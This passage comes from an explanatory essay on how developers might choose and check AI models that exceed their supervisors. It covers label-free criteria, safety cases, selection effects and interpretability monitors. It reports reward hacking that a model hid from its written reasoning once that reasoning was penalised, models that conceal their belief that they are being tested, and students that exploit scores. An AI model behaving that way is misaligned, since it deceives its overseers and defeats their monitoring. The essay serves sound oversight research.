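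Which questions the labels cover is again a bigger problem than how many labels there are. Checking 150 disagreements about next year's events takes a year, and by then the developer may have had to choose a student. Some outcomes are known only after the harm is done, and some are never known because they depend on what the developer does. If R wrongly rejects a program and the developer discards it, nobody finds out that it would have worked. To get these labels, the developer has to run some rejected programs, which is safe only if a bad program can do little damage.

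An outcome is also only as trustworthy as the way people observe it. In the vault example, if someone has tampered with the camera, checking it again a week later will not show that the diamond is gone. A person has to go into the vault, examine the diamond, and be able to recognize a fake.

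## What follows for overseeing superhuman models

Each label-free criterion favors the student that learned the truth only if some assumption holds, for example that the supervisor's errors are random. A developer with no better way to choose a student may still want to use such a criterion. How safe that is depends on what happens when its assumption is false.

### The assumption needs its own evidence

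A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer wants a student to approve programs, and keeps the checkpoint that best matches held-out labels from human engineers. The argument that this student tracks the truth depends on the engineers' mistakes being mostly random, so the safety case has to state that they are and give some evidence for it.

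The developer could have specialists recheck a random sample of the labels, then look for a recognizable kind of program that the engineers mislabel more often than not. Finding one would show that the errors are learnable, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence that they aren't, because the sample may miss rare kinds of program and the specialists may overlook the same bugs as the engineers.

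This uses trusted labels, which a label-free criterion was meant to avoid. But the developer needs them only to test one claim about the engineers, and can reuse the result for every student trained on those engineers' labels.

Another objection is that all engineering relies on assumptions. A bridge designer assumes that the steel has a certain strength, but can check this by loading a piece of the same steel until it breaks. A developer can test a criterion only on questions with known answers, and has to assume that the others are similar.

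Some developers now list such assumptions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Outsiders also need a way to check these assumptions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's safety argument on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers in this position can judge whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they must take the evidence on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect different terms for future reviews.

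### Failures without a warning

A criterion's score usually looks the same whether or not its assumption holds. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used GPT-2 to supervise a much larger student, with 14 billion parameters, and trained it with and without the auxiliary confidence loss, which strengthens the student's own answers.

| Accuracy | Science questions (SciQ) | Questions about a passage (BoolQ) |
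|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Student, ordinary finetuning | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% |

The loss helped on the science questions but made the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ. The supervisor's accuracy was almost the same on both tasks, so a developer could not have used it to predict the harm. With a stronger supervisor, the loss helped on BoolQ too. A developer can tell whether the loss helped or hurt only by checking the student against the true labels.

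Canavan and colleagues describe how a developer might use an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test the method on real cases, so its flaws might stay hidden until it failed catastrophically.

Waiting for a bad student's mistakes to show up in use may mean waiting for the harm itself. It is better to plant cases with known answers. The developer could insert a certain kind of bug into 100 programs and mix them with the rest. If the student catches all 100, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such bugs, because a student that missed 3% would catch them all with a probability of only

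$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

This provides no evidence about bugs that nobody thought to plant. Canavan and colleagues similarly recommend testing unsupervised methods on datasets with the difficulties expected in real use. But they warn that real tasks may have other difficulties, so a method could pass their tests and still fail without anyone noticing.

### Rejecting students and vouching for them

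A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, which can be enough to reject a student. Passing provides much weaker evidence, and more checks may not strengthen it. Suppose a student is equally likely to be truth-tracking or an imitator. A truth-tracking student that makes no slips passes every check. Half of the possible imitators copy a consistent supervisor, so they also pass every check. The other half fail each check with a probability of 10%, independently. After *n* passes, the probability that the student tracks the truth is

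$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^n}$$

This is 50% before any checks and about 60% after ten. It can never exceed 67%, because checks of this kind can't expose imitators whose supervisor is consistent.

Passing a test supports a scientific theory only if rival theories would probably have failed it. Likewise, a student's long record of passes is weak evidence that it learned the truth if an imitator would probably have passed too. A developer should therefore prefer checks that an imitator is likely to fail. If the supervisor thinks 91 is prime, asking for the product of 7 and 13 is more useful than asking a thousand questions about whether a statement and its negation are both true. To choose such checks, the developer needs some idea of where the supervisor might be wrong.

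### Selection favors students that exploit the score

So far, the score has measured a student that already exists. Using it to choose among many students makes it less trustworthy, because a student that scores high for the wrong reason is more likely to be chosen.

Suppose 99% of candidates are ordinary students. Their accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and each student's score is its accuracy plus an independent random error with the same standard deviation. The other 1% have learned something that always scores higher than any ordinary student, but they answer only 60% of questions correctly. The developer keeps the candidate with the highest score.

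| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the score | Average accuracy of the winner | The same, if all candidates were ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 60.0% | 89.2% |

Selection helps at first, because the score contains information about accuracy. The developer does best with six or seven candidates. With a thousand, the winner has a higher score but is almost certainly one of the worst students. To find the best number of candidates, the developer would need to know how common the exploiting students are, which it can't tell from the scores.

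The developer could select less aggressively, for example by discarding the lower-scoring half of a thousand candidates and choosing at random from the rest. All the exploiting students survive, but they make up only 2% of the remaining candidates, so the chosen student's accuracy averages about 82%. This protects the developer if the score is unsound, but gives up much of the benefit of selection if the score is sound.

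Training on a score applies far more optimization pressure than choosing among a thousand finished models, because it adjusts the model in whatever direction raises the score. The best-known example is training on human approval. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and coauthors found that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Canavan and colleagues cite this result as a reason to look for methods that do not rely on human judgment. Label-free scores avoid the weaknesses of human judges, but a model can learn to exploit these scores too.

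Google has since measured a similar effect with a different score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The model openly discussed reward hacking 61% less, but the share of its hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

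*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes two further results from Google's safety report. Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26% during the run. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A developer who counted only mentions would have concluded that reward hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

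This was one small run that did not contribute to any production model, and it concerns shortcuts rather than mistaken supervisors. But it shows that a measure of good behavior can improve while the behavior gets worse. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Reading the model's internals

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training strategies that depend on a model's behavior. Two models can give the same answers throughout training but compute them differently, so a tool that reads activations might tell the models apart.

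A student's activations could show whether its answer contradicts its own beliefs, although they cannot show by themselves whether a program works. On most accounts, what a model treats as likely depends on its own computations, and the developer has a complete record of those. The difficulty is establishing which pattern of activations stands for "this program works" and which for "the engineer will approve this program".

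Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that attempts this translation. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and describes it in words.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
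3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The closeness of the reconstruction to the original activation is a label-free score, because no step uses a correct description. If the verbalizer always swapped "safe" and "stolen", the reconstructor could learn the swapped meanings and the score would be just as high. A complete swap is unlikely, because both models start out using words in their ordinary senses. It is easier to imagine the verbalizer writing "the program works" when the activation means "the engineer will approve", which would lower the score only slightly if the two nearly always go together.

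Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they looked for other evidence. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team corroborated these findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

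*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a tool that takes a direction in a model's activations and writes example texts that should activate it strongly. Anyone can check a text by running it through the model and measuring the activation. This shows whether the text activates the direction, but people still have to interpret what the texts have in common. If "this program works" and "this program passed review" both activate a direction strongly, the check does not show which of the two the direction represents.

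To settle that, researchers need cases in which they know the answer. The interpretability company Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. This encouraging result suggests that models often represent their own misbehavior distinctly. But the researchers had to identify some instances of reward hacking without the signal to establish the link. A student that sincerely shares its supervisor's mistake may show no such signal, because it doesn't represent the mistake as wrong.

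A method that works on known cases may also fail on others. Cooney's lie detectors, for example, did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

Developers could validate these tools the way doctors validate a blood test, by trying them on cases where the answer is already known before using them on new ones. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones and nothing selects for cases that escape the test. Developers can break the second condition by using the tools in training, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work for interpretability methods. Doing so would take the training strategy outside their theorem, but it would also reward any change that makes the tool report honesty, including changes to how the model represents its beliefs. Google's result with written reasoning is a reason to expect this problem. Keeping a tool out of training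 and using it only for occasional checks reduces the pressure, but discarding every model that fails still selects for models that pass.

The companies that build such tools do not yet rely on them alone. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team has turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and usable tools are needed more urgently because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

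Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and now measures its progress with empirical feedback.

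### Useful on average or safe in the worst case

Researchers disagree about how much these problems count against label-free methods. Some expect pretrained models to favor the truth often enough to make the methods worth using. Burns gave a probability of about 75% to 80% that future models will represent the truth in their activations much as current models represent simpler features, even on questions people cannot answer, or that developers will easily be able to make them do so. Experiments in which students beat their supervisors support this view, as does the success of internal coherence maximization on common misconceptions.

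Others, including Christiano and colleagues, want a method that works however training shapes the model, because a single failure in a very capable system could be irreversible. They therefore reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail.

Much of the disagreement comes down to what a failure costs. Suppose a criterion picks a truth-tracking student for 95% of tasks, and a developer uses it for 20 tasks with independent outcomes. One failure is expected, and the chance of at least one is

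$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If each student suggests programs for a person to inspect, 19 good students more than make up for one bad one, but if each controls something that could cause a disaster, a 64% chance that at least one fails is unacceptable. The outcomes also may not be independent, since all 20 choices can fail together if they rely on the same false assumption.

Demanding a guarantee also has a drawback, because nobody has found a method that provides one. Friedl and colleagues define the problem precisely but offer no solution. A developer who rejects every label-free method still has to train the model on something, usually human approval, which has its own failures. The developer could instead avoid using the model for tasks that nobody can check, but would then lose whatever it could have contributed to them.

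A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what a student is allowed to do. If a student selected without ground truth only flags suspicious programs for engineers to examine, an imitator does little damage, because the engineers would have missed the same bugs without it, provided that using it does not make them less careful. A student like R would waste the engineers' time on sound programs, but they could notice that and stop using it. If the student instead approves programs on its own, any faulty programs it approves go into use without anyone checking them.
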